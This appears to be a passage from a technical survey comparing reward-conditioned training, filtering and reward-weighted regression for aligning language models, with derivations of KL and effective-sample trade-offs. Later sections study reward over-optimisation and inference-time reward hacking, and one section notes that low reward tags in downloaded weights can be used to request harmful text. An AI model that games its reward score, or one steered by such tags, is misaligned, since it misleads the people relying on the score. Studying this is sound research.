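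The coarsest reward label is a "good" token in the prompt for answers that score above a threshold and a "bad" token for the rest. By Bayes' rule, the target distribution given "good" is the same as the target of filtering at that threshold. Any difference between the two methods in practice must come from what the network learns from the answers marked "bad".

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) sorts the answers by reward, divides them into equal groups, and puts a new token in front of each prompt to mark its answer's group. With five groups, the top token covers the highest-scoring fifth of the data, whatever scale the reward uses. Unlike the offline methods, Quark keeps sampling new answers under the top token as it trains, and it adds a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original.

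Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic. For 52% of harmless prompts, at least one of the original model's 25 continuations was toxic. Quark cut this to 3.5% and PPO to 4.4%. Using more groups reduced toxicity further, because the top group then had a higher average reward, but it made the text slightly less fluent.

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single reward with several ratings, such as quality, helpfulness and humour. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, a 13-billion-parameter model learns to predict nine ratings from 0 to 4 and then labels existing answers with them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trains on those answers with the ratings in its input. The user can then ask for a helpful answer without also asking for a funny one. But nine ratings with five levels each allow nearly two million combinations, and a dataset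 of ordinary size cannot contain most of them. The combination a user wants may have few examples, even if each rating on its own has many.

The label can also be written in words. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to comment on dialogue answers and conditioned a model on the comments. That model stayed close to the SFT model, but the paper's version of SteerLM moved far from it and produced text with very high perplexity, a sign that its wording had become unusual. The result is weak evidence against SteerLM itself because the paper's version differed from the original in several details.

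In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put rewards in the prompt without any training. They show a model its earlier attempts at a task, each with a numerical score, and ask it to try again. The attempts improve as the list grows. Unlike in reward-conditioned training, the scores describe past answers rather than set a target for the next one.

### A weak incentive to follow the tag

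Nothing in the loss requires the model to use the tag. The model uses it only because the tag makes the response easier to predict, and the most that the tag can save is the mutual information between response and reward:

$$I(y; r \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, r) \;\le\; H(r \mid x)$$

A reward tag with two equally common values can lower the loss by at most 0.69 nats per response, and one with five can lower it by at most 1.61. A 300-token response with an average loss of 1 nat per token has a total loss of 300 nats, so a model that ignored the tag could still come within about half a per cent of the lowest possible loss. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the tag works, and the trainer has to check by sampling answers under different tags and scoring them.

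*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's loss has no term to make answers match the requested ratings. Its replacement, SteerLM 2.0, trains the model to match the Bayes target, which is how likely each answer should be given the requested ratings. This target is computed using a reward model that gives the probability of each set of ratings for an answer. Training samples several answers from the original SteerLM model and reduces the KL divergence between the new model and the target. The new model's answers follow the request more closely, but the method needs an extra round of sampling and a reward model that outputs probabilities.

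The other remedy is to make the tag more informative. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) condition a model throughout pretraining on a vocabulary of 844 features of the text to come. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Each stretch of text comes with a list of features it contains and features it lacks. They also splice together segments from different documents, so that the preceding text predicts what follows less well and the model has to rely more on the features.

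### What the bad answers add

Conditioning on the "good" tag and filtering have the same ideal target, so the reason to keep bad answers is that data is limited. The network uses the same parameters for every tag, so answers with a low tag can still teach it vocabulary, facts and the form of a response. The contrast between tags can also teach it to distinguish a good answer, such as "Canberra", from a bad one, such as "Sydney".

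Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the Decision Transformer with imitation of the top X per cent of the data. On eight robot-control datasets with plenty of data, the Decision Transformer scored 56.1 on average and imitation of the top 10 per cent scored 56.7, against 39.5 for imitating everything. On four Atari games they used only 1% of the available recordings, and the pattern changed:

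| Game | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In all four games, filtering did worse than no filtering because it left too little data. Conditioning benefited from the labels without discarding any examples, and it beat plain imitation in every game but Qbert. The Breakout result varied by nearly 100 points across only three training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

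Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison for text. When they trained on the top group alone instead of all five, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. But the perplexity of the text rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model had overfitted to a few high-scoring texts. In another run they trained on the top group without any reward token, and toxicity was much higher (14.6%) while the text stayed fluent. Removing the token should have made little difference, because it is the same for every example in that group. The comparison supports keeping the other groups, but something besides the choice of data must have affected it.

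The labels also help on prompts with no good answer. If "Sydney" is the only recorded answer to a question, reward-weighted regression trains the model to output it, while conditioning trains the model to output it under a tag of −1. The model's answer under a tag of 2 depends on what it has learned from other prompts, and could still be "Sydney", particularly if it has learned to ignore the tag.

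### When a high request gives a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning works under three assumptions. The first is coverage: for every prompt, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data policy's answers earn the requested reward. The second is that outcomes are nearly deterministic, so that the same action in the same state leads to something other than its usual result with probability at most $\epsilon$. The third is that the operator lowers the target by each reward received, which a single answer satisfies automatically. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run has $H$ steps, then

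$$\text{requested return} - \text{expected return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

For a single answer, $H = 1$. If one score in a hundred is unusual and a tenth of the answers receive the requested reward, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If only one answer in a hundred receives it, the bound is 1.02, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. With a fixed reward model, $\epsilon$ is zero and the language model's answers receive exactly the requested reward.

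To find the best policy, the operator has to ask for the highest reward achievable on each prompt. When rewards are on a common scale, one number can't do this for all prompts, because the highest achievable reward varies between them. Asking for 4 works for prompt A, whose best answer scores 4, but the coverage assumption fails for prompt B, whose best answer scores 0. Per-prompt scores largely solve this, since the best answers to both prompts then score 1.34.

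The bound above also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. A second theorem bounds the error added by imperfect training. For a single answer to prompts like those in the training set, this error is at most $\sqrt{2L}/\alpha$, where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the fitted model and the Bayes target. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an average divergence of just 0.005 nats makes the bound reach 1. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to predict a real language model's performance, but it correctly shows that rare rewards are the problem.

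In long tasks, a high total return can be extremely rare even when each step is easy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example with $H$ steps in which conditioning on return needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ recorded runs before it prefers the better first action. For 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps avoid this growth, but filtering by total reward has much the same weakness as conditioning.

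### When high rewards come from luck

The assumption that outcomes are nearly deterministic matters because, without it, requesting a high score can favor the answer with the lower average. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of two answers to a prompt. The steady answer always scores 6. The risky answer scores 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its average is 1. Only the risky answer scores 10, so the Bayes target for a request of 10 is the risky answer every time.

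| Method | Chance of the steady answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 50% | 3.50 |
| Filtering, $t = 5$ | 91% | 5.55 |
| Filtering, $t = 8$ | 0% | 1.00 |
| Weighting, $\beta = 5$ | 67% | 4.35 |
| Weighting, $\beta = 1$ | 15% | 1.77 |
| Raw reward as weight | 86% | 5.29 |
| Conditioning on 10 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Conditioning on 6 | 100% | 6.00 |

All three methods can fail here when their settings most strongly favour high reward. A threshold of 8 keeps only the samples that happened to score 10. Exponential weighting compares the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ for the two answers, and a rare 10 dominates that average when $\beta$ is below about 1.8. Using the raw reward as the weight, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, is safer because each answer's total weight then depends only on its average reward.

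Conditioning has both the best and the worst result in the table. Requesting a reward of 6 gives the ideal policy, but the usual advice is to request the maximum, and nothing in the training data shows that this is a mistake. Brandfonbrener and colleagues have a similar example in which one action always gives a reward of $1-\epsilon$ and the other gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Requesting 1 always selects the second action, however small $\epsilon$ is.

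The problem is smaller with pass/fail rewards. An answer's chance of passing is also its average reward, so conditioning on a pass multiplies the answer's probability under the data policy by its average reward. Filtering for passes trains the model toward the same distribution. A less reliable answer can then become more likely than a more reliable one only if the data contain more of it. For example, suppose the data policy writes one answer 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. If the first passes 90% of the time and the second 10%, the trained model writes each half the time.

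A fixed reward model that scores one complete response introduces no such luck, although its scores can be wrong. The following kinds of data do contain luck:

- Scores from single raters. An answer that one reader in ten loves and the rest dislike will have some tens in the data, while a solid answer that everyone finds good may have none.
- Conversations with many turns. Suppose a user tells a support assistant that the internet is down. The advice to restart the router might fix the problem at once for one user in ten and annoy the others, while a question about the router's lights leads to a decent result nearly every time. If users score the whole conversation, the top scores go to the guess.
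- Judges and tests that vary. A language model that grades by sampling can give the same answer different grades, and some software tests fail at random.

Averaging several scores for each answer before training removes most of the problem. In the example, the two answers would get tags of 6 and 1, and a request for the highest reward in the data would select the steady one. Fitting a reward model to the individual ratings has a similar effect, because the model learns to predict something close to the typical judgement. In a conversation, the luck comes from the user's situation, so rescoring the same transcript does not average it out. The trainer would need several conversations that begin the same way. Chen and colleagues suggested conditioning on a distribution of returns instead of a single return when outcomes are random, but did not try it.

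### Choosing the request more carefully

Conditioning also can't combine the good parts of different runs. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness. In its example, three recorded runs earn totals of 80, 81 and 75. Conditioning can at best reproduce the run that earned 81, although combining actions from different runs would earn more.

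At every step, their method sets the target to the highest return that any recorded run achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting each reward received from the previous target. They train a second model to predict that return and prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as any policy that uses the subtraction rule. Chen and colleagues had used the same idea in a small illustration with paths through a graph, setting the target at each node to the largest possible return. Their model found shortest paths after training only on random walks.

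A single response has no steps to combine, so for one-turn text the method amounts to predicting the best reward in the data for each prompt and requesting it. This would fix the mismatch between prompts A and B, but it would not correct for luck, because the highest recorded reward in the example is the lucky 10. The method is best suited to deterministic settings, where Liu and colleagues begin their analysis of how much data it needs.

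In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) treat the request as a setting to tune by experiment. In their simulated control tasks, the operator requests both a reward and a limit on safety costs. The trained policies often missed the request, exceeding the limit on some tasks and being needlessly cautious on others. Wachi and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are nearly deterministic, the gap between requested and actual returns varies smoothly with the request, apart from small errors. Their program therefore starts with requests known to be safe, fits a curve to the results and moves only to requests that the curve predicts to be safe.

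The same kind of test is easy to run on a language model. The trainer can sample answers to a few hundred prompts under each of several tags, score them and keep the tag with the best average. In the luck example, this would show that requesting a score of 10 yields an average of 1, while requesting 6 yields 6. All the tags can be tested on one trained model, whereas each new threshold or temperature requires training again.

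Trainers who want to follow supervised training with online reinforcement learning need to change how they tag answers. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) studied this on simulated robots. Supervised training labels each run with the return it earned, even if the operator had asked for more. PPO and similar methods divide the new policy's probability for an action by that of the policy that produced it, and this ratio is valid only if both probabilities are computed with the original request. When the request was replaced with the return earned, the ratios became unstable, and training collapsed on one task and never got started on another. Keeping the original request solved the problem.

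### Bad answers stay in the model

Averaging a perfectly fitted model's answers over all tags, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the data, gives back the data policy:

$$\sum_r P_D(r \mid x)\,\pi_D(y \mid x, r) = \pi_D(y \mid x)$$

Training teaches the model to associate bad answers with low reward tags, but the model can still produce them. When Hu and colleagues asked their model "How can I improve my time management skills?", it gave a list of useful advice with a tag of 5, a vague question with a tag of 0, and a garbled request for Python code about differential equations with a tag of −5.

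Their reward measured helpfulness, so a low tag produced useless text. If the reward measured harmlessness, a low tag would prompt the model to produce harmful text, and the model would have been trained on such text at full weight. Filtering leaves harmful answers out of the final training data, and reward-weighted regression gives them little weight. A model trained with either method might still produce harmful text, since it may have learned to do so in pretraining, but neither method adds a tag that can be used to request it.

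A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert the tag itself and delete anything resembling a tag from users' messages. It can't do this for anyone who downloads the weights. Lu and colleagues propose erasing the parameters that represent the low-reward tokens before release. They expect this to reduce bad behaviour but not eliminate it, because the rest of the network is unchanged. The proposal also requires a separate token for each reward level, because a tag such as −5.0 consists of ordinary digits and punctuation, which the model needs for other purposes.

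Even when the tag is correct, the rest of the text also affects the model's output. A model trained on mixed data learns to infer from the words so far what kind of document it is continuing, and Castillo and colleagues point out that whoever writes those words can influence the inference. A long prompt full of poor or hostile writing is evidence for a low reward, even if the tag indicates a high one. In theory, an explicit tag should override that evidence, but the model has only a weak incentive to rely on the tag.

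Castillo and colleagues therefore take the control signal out of the text. A separate encoder network processes the requested features, and the network that writes the text can read the encoder's output but can't change it. User messages don't enter the encoder. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models. The design protects the request from people who can only write text, but anyone who controls the encoder's input can still ask for whatever the training data contained.

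## How strongly to favour high reward, and what errors in the reward do

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a threshold of 0 favours high reward more strongly than a temperature of 1 or a requested reward of 5. If a comparison uses a strong setting for one method and a weak one for another, the result mostly reflects the settings. To make the methods comparable, we assume that for each prompt, the rewards of the data policy's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The figures below are calculated from this assumption, not measured in experiments.

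### Three settings on one scale

All three methods multiply the data policy by a weight $w(r)$ and rescale the result. Three quantities describe the target, where every average is over the data policy's answers:

$$\text{mean reward} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,r]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\log w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \log \mathbb{E}[w], \qquad \text{effective share} = \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

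The effective share is the effective sample size divided by the number of examples. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted set. Two examples with equal weights count as 2, but two with weights of 9 and 1 count as 1.22.

A filter gives answers a weight of 1 if their reward is above $t$ and 0 if it is below. If a fraction $p$ of the answers pass, the KL divergence is $-\log p$ and the effective share is $p$. The mean reward is the height of the normal curve at $t$ divided by $p$. At $t = 0$ this is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80.

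For reward-weighted regression, multiplying the normal curve by $\exp(r/\beta)$ moves it to the right by $1/\beta$ without changing its width:

$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{r/\beta} = e^{1/(2\beta^2)}\,e^{-(r - 1/\beta)^2/2}$$

The mean reward is therefore $1/\beta$, and $\mathbb{E}[w] = e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$. Under the target, $\log w = r/\beta$ averages $1/\beta^2$, so the KL divergence is $1/\beta^2 - 1/(2\beta^2) = 1/(2\beta^2)$. Squaring the weights halves the temperature, so $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{2/\beta^2}$ and the effective share is $e^{-1/\beta^2}$.

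Conditioning on a reward tag with one decimal place keeps only the answers whose rewards fall in a band 0.1 wide. The KL divergence and the effective share can therefore be computed from the fraction of answers in that band, as they can for a filter.

| Target | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, $t = 0$ | +0.80 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Filter, $t = 1$ | +1.53 | 1.84 | 16% |
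| Best of four answers | +1.03 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 5$ | +0.20 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 1$ | +1.00 | 0.50 | 37% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 0.85$ | +1.18 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 0.5$ | +2.00 | 2.00 | 1.8% |
| Conditioning on 1.0 | +1.00 | 3.72 | 2.4% |
| Conditioning on 2.0 | +2.00 | 5.22 | 0.5% |

The KL figure for the best of four comes from the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines.

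Weighting at $\beta = 5$ is almost plain SFT. $\beta$ has to fall to 0.85 to move the policy as far as a filter at 0 does. Weighting then yields a reward of +1.18, against the filter's +0.80, but leaves half as much effective data as the filter.

Conditioning on a reward of 1.0 gives the same mean reward as weighting at $\beta = 1$ but seven times the divergence in nats, because its target excludes answers that score 1.3 as well as those that score −1. A real network probably blurs neighbouring tags together, which would make the divergence smaller than this.

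A request for 5.0, the tag that produced Hu and colleagues' useful time-management advice, is far beyond the data. The expected number of answers scoring 5 or more is about 0.03 in 100,000, so a trainer would need about 3.5 million answers to expect one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ as a ceiling on the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws, which is 4.8 for 100,000. The model therefore has to extrapolate from lower tags, and the loss does not constrain how it does so.

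### Reward, divergence and data

Weighting earns the most reward for a given KL divergence, because its target is the solution of the KL-penalised objective. Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact gain. Averaging the earlier identity $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_D) + \beta\log Z(x)$ under $\pi^*$, then under $\pi_D$, and subtracting gives

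$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_D) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

When rewards are normally distributed, both divergences equal $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $1/\beta$, which is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling the gain therefore requires four times the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had proved that gains grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence when the tails of the reward are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, a condition the exact formula does not need.

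Paes and colleagues compared this limit with actual methods on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-$N$ sampling, with $N$ up to 10,000, stayed close to the limit throughout, while PPO and a related online method, GRPO, fell well below it. Best-of-$N$ only selects among samples, so it has no training error. Reward-weighted regression has the ideal target but must still fit a network to it, and these results don't show how close to the limit it would come.

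At a given KL divergence, filtering keeps the largest possible effective share of the data. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL. The order-2 member equals minus the logarithm of the effective share and is never smaller than the KL divergence. The effective share is therefore at most $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, and a filter reaches that maximum because it gives every kept answer the same weight. When rewards are normally distributed, the effective share under weighting is the square of the filter's share at the same KL, for example 25% against 50%, or 2.5% against 16%.

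The ranking can change when data is the scarcer resource. At an effective share of 16%, the filter gives a gain of +1.53 and exponential weighting only +1.36. Zhang and colleagues' solution for order 2 shows that the best weights for a given share are zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. With the threshold at 0, these weights give +1.25 with 32% of the data, while a filter gives +1.12 and exponential weights +1.07 at the same share. Apart from its probability ratio, A-LoL uses this rule, with the advantage in place of the reward.

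### Where the normal assumption breaks

In the formulas, $\beta$ is expressed in standard deviations of a prompt's rewards. Without that scaling, if the standard deviation is $s$, the gain from weighting is $s^2/\beta$ and the KL divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so a single $\beta$ moves the model much further on prompts whose answers vary widely in reward.

Right-or-wrong rewards are far from normally distributed. If 10% of answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, filtering gives a target that is always correct, while weighting at $\beta = 1$ gives one that is correct 23% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best value in Mu and colleagues' experiments, the weighted target is correct 99.96% of the time. So a temperature that is extreme for normally distributed rewards can be reasonable for rewards between 0 and 1.

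Small groups of answers lack the tails of a normal distribution. Weighting the per-prompt scores of prompt A's four answers at $\beta = 1$ gives a mean of +0.83 with 56% of the data, whereas normally distributed scores would give +1.00 with 37%. No weighting of $K$ distinct answers can move the target more than $\log K$ nats (2.08 for eight answers) from equal weights.

The best-of-$n$ formula for divergence also fails when a few answers have most of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* constructs examples in which the true divergence stops growing, then starts again only when $n$ reaches the thousands and a rare, higher-scoring answer appears among the samples.

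Strong weighting depends on answers that the dataset may not contain. The average of the squared weights comes mainly from rewards near $2/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ these are rewards near 4, and only about 3 answers in 100,000 score above that. The effective sample size computed from a dataset without such answers will usually be larger than the formula gives, even though the estimate is less reliable.

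### Choosing $t$, $\beta$ and the target reward

Much of the tuning can happen before training. For filtering and weighting, the trainer can compute the mean reward, KL divergence and effective sample size for a grid of settings directly from the scored samples. Paes and colleagues show that these estimates converge to the true values as samples accumulate. In their tests, the estimated gain usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though it took longer at small $\beta$. Offline datasets rarely have that many answers to one prompt, so the estimates have to pool normalised scores across prompts.

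A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Discard settings whose effective sample size is too small to train on. With 100,000 answers, $\beta = 1$ leaves about 37,000 effective examples and $\beta = 0.5$ about 1,800. The count should also cover the number of prompts that still contribute, since a few easy prompts can supply most of the total.
2. Pick settings for the three methods that predict the same KL divergence, and train one model for each. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes curves of reward against KL as the usual way to compare methods, and two or three settings per method are enough to sketch one.
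3. Measure the divergence and the reward on held-out prompts. The data policy's probabilities are unknown when people wrote some of the answers, but a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset can stand in for it. If the divergences still differ, compare the methods at equal held-out reward and see which lost less of whatever else matters, such as fluency.
4. For conditioning, raise the requested reward in steps and plot the measured reward against it. While the model follows the tag, the points rise along a line. The highest useful request is where they flatten or fall.

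The measured reward will usually flatten at a tag well below the highest in the data, because so few examples carry the highest tags.

All of this tunes the model to the score. If the score contains errors, a setting that looks best may be too strong.

### When part of the score is error

Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, and that quality accounts for a share $\rho$ of the score's variance. An answer with a score of $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$ and an expected error of $(1-\rho)s$.

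Filtering, weighting and conditioning choose answers only by their scores, so each method's real gain is $\rho$ times its apparent gain. With $\rho = 0.5$, a filter at 0 gains 0.40 instead of 0.80, and weighting at $\beta = 1$ gains 0.50 instead of 1.00. The KL cost is the same as before. The trainer pays full price for half the improvement and should buy less of it. Maximising the real gain minus $\beta_0$ per nat means choosing the $u = 1/\beta$ that maximises $\rho u - \beta_0 u^2/2$, which gives

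$$\beta = \beta_0 / \rho$$

A trainer who would use $\beta = 1$ with a perfect score should use $\beta = 2$ when half the score's variance is error. To estimate $\rho$, the trainer can get careful ratings for a sample of answers, compute their correlation with the score within prompts, and square it.

Averaging several reward models raises $\rho$. If each has $\rho = 0.5$ and their errors are independent, the average of four has $\rho = 0.8$. Paes and colleagues prove that, with this averaging, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches its ideal value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their proof assumes that the models are right on average, which fails if they all reward length, because the average then rewards length too.

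If errors in the reward are normally distributed, the ranking of the methods doesn't change, and favouring high reward more strongly never lowers real quality. Both conclusions fail for other kinds of error.

### Why extreme scores can mislead

A very high score can come from a very good answer with an ordinary error or from an ordinary answer with a very large error. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. For two answers with the same score, one with a quality of 1 and one with a quality of 0, the table gives the factor by which that score favours the better answer under three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

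| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-$t$ errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

If the errors in the reward are normal, their tails are thin, so higher scores are ever stronger evidence of quality. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so a high score and an even higher one give equally strong evidence. Student-$t$ errors have heavy tails, so as the score rises, the likelihood ratio favouring higher quality shrinks towards 1, the value at which a score carries no information about quality.

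In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove how errors in the reward affect best-of-$N$ selection when real quality has an upper limit. As $N$ grows, the selected answer's quality rises towards the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and returns to the average of an unselected answer if they are heavy-tailed. The same applies to a very high threshold or requested reward, since both select by the top of the score distribution.

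Exponential weights are especially sensitive to heavy tails. Take 1,000 answers with normal scores, and add one mediocre answer that receives a score of 12 by mistake:

| Method | Share of the total weight on the mistaken answer |
|---|---|
| Filter, $t = 0$ | 0.2% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 5$ | 1.1% |
| Weights rising in a straight line above 0 | 2.9% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 1$ | 99% |

At $\beta = 1$ the effective sample size falls from about 370 to 1, so monitoring it would reveal the problem. Clipping the scores or replacing them with ranks would fix it. Best-of-$N$ and filters that keep a top percentage already use only ranks.

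The KL divergence can also stay small when this problem occurs. Suppose training moves a thousandth of the probability onto answers that the data policy produces one time in a million. The divergence is then about 0.006 nats. If those answers have scores around 10,000, the mean score rises by about 10. But the effective share drops to 50%, because it depends on the squares of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested this online with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores from common reward models were roughly normally distributed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the magnitude of each reward to a power between 6 and 10, which preserved the order. They then scored the policy's outputs with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Penalties based on Rényi divergences of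 order 2 to 10 mostly prevented the collapse.

Offline training is partly protected from errors in the reward model because it can only favour overrated answers that are already in its data, whereas an online policy can find new ones, including strings of nonsense. Conditioning on a reward higher than any in the data weakens this protection.

### When wrong answers have more variable scores

A reward model's errors may also vary more on wrong solutions, some of which look convincing, than on correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that this difference alone can make strong selection harmful, even when scores are normally distributed and correct solutions score higher on average.

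For example, let half the answers be correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. Let the wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The share of correct answers in each target is then:

| Method | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 63% ($t = 0$) | 66% ($t = 1$) | 50% ($t = 3$) | 26% ($t = 4$) |
| Weighting | 54% ($\beta = 5$) | 60% ($\beta = 1.25$) | 50% ($\beta = 0.625$) | 38% ($\beta = 0.5$) |
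| Conditioning | 65% (on 1) | 69% (on 2) | 37% (on 4) | 12% (on 5) |

All three methods improve on the data at first and end up worse than no selection at all. The mean score rises at every step, so the trainer would see nothing wrong in it. For best-of-$n$, Yano and colleagues estimate the point where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

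Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. In the example, $n^\star$ is about 7, but it would be about 3,000 if the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5. Because the estimate is so sensitive, it is better used as a warning than as a setting for $n$. Yano and colleagues also compute $n^\star$ without correctness labels, by fitting two normal curves to the scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers.

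### Over-optimisation in practice

As optimisation against a reward model continues, the reward model's score generally keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with best-of-$N$ on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with $N$ and then declined.

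Their theory links the damage to the effective share. They measure coverage by a coefficient $C$, the average of $\pi/\pi_D$ under the target policy $\pi$ (their base model plays the part of the data policy). This is 1 divided by the effective share: 2 for a filter at 0 and $e^{1/\beta^2}$ for weighting. If the score's root-mean-square error on the data is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the target's answers is at most

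$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\text{effective share}}}$$

The limit is $1.4\varepsilon$ for a filter at 0, $2\varepsilon$ for weighting at the same KL divergence, and $7.4\varepsilon$ at $\beta = 0.5$. These are worst cases, where the errors are exactly where the weights are largest. Huang and colleagues prove that when $C$ is at least 16, some errors of size $\varepsilon$ will leave any method at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ short of the policy it is meant to match. Their remedy uses the straight-line weights described above, which keep $C$ small.

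Favouring high reward as strongly as people do in practice doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, with several reward models. The top-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, and only in code generation.

One experiment deliberately produced a clear failure by giving a reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy then peaked at $N = 4$ instead of 64 and fell by 6 percentage points by $N = 256$. Masking the question's text but keeping its place in the input caused no significant decline. The malformed input therefore seems to have caused the failure, which is a good reason to check the format before scoring a whole dataset.

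*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used rejection sampling on film reviews. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate against human-written text rose from 28.4% with 16 samples to 34.2% with 128, and was still improving at that largest sample size. A reward model trained to give cautious scores did better at every size, but its win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.2%, so most of its advantage was already present at 16 samples.

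There is less evidence on filtered training itself. *RePO* (2025) varied how strictly a method for learning from preference pairs filters its data. Win rates on two chat benchmarks rose with moderate filtering and fell with stricter filtering. That method compares pairs instead of using a reward threshold, so the result only suggests that filtered maximum likelihood might behave the same way.

### Tuning against a more reliable score

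A small set of trusted ratings, from careful human judges or from tests that the reward model never saw, makes it possible to look for the peak before training. For each candidate setting, the trainer computes the weighted average of the trusted ratings $q$ using the weights from the ordinary score:

$$\text{predicted quality} = \frac{\sum_i w(r_i)\,q_i}{\sum_i w(r_i)}$$

This estimates the quality of a perfectly fitted model, and the best setting is the one with the highest estimate. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) automate a similar search for best-of-$n$ and its variants with a program called HedgeTune, which also needs true rewards for a sample of answers.

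Average true reward can change direction more than once as selection gets stronger, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point whatever the true reward is. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward is then 0.61 for the best of 3 answers, 0.05 for the best of 50 and 0.99 for the best of 5,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that the curve has no more turning points than the relationship between score percentile and true reward. Scanning the whole grid of selection strengths is therefore wiser than stopping at the first decline.

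The ratings need to include enough high-scoring answers. If the trainer rates 1,000 answers at random, a filter that keeps scores above 0 averages over about 500 of them. Weighting at $\beta = 0.5$ has an effective sample of only 18, so its estimate has a standard error of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. Only about ten of the rated answers would fall in the top percentile of scores. Rating more of the high-scoring answers, and correcting the weights for the oversampling, gives a much better estimate where errors do the most harm.

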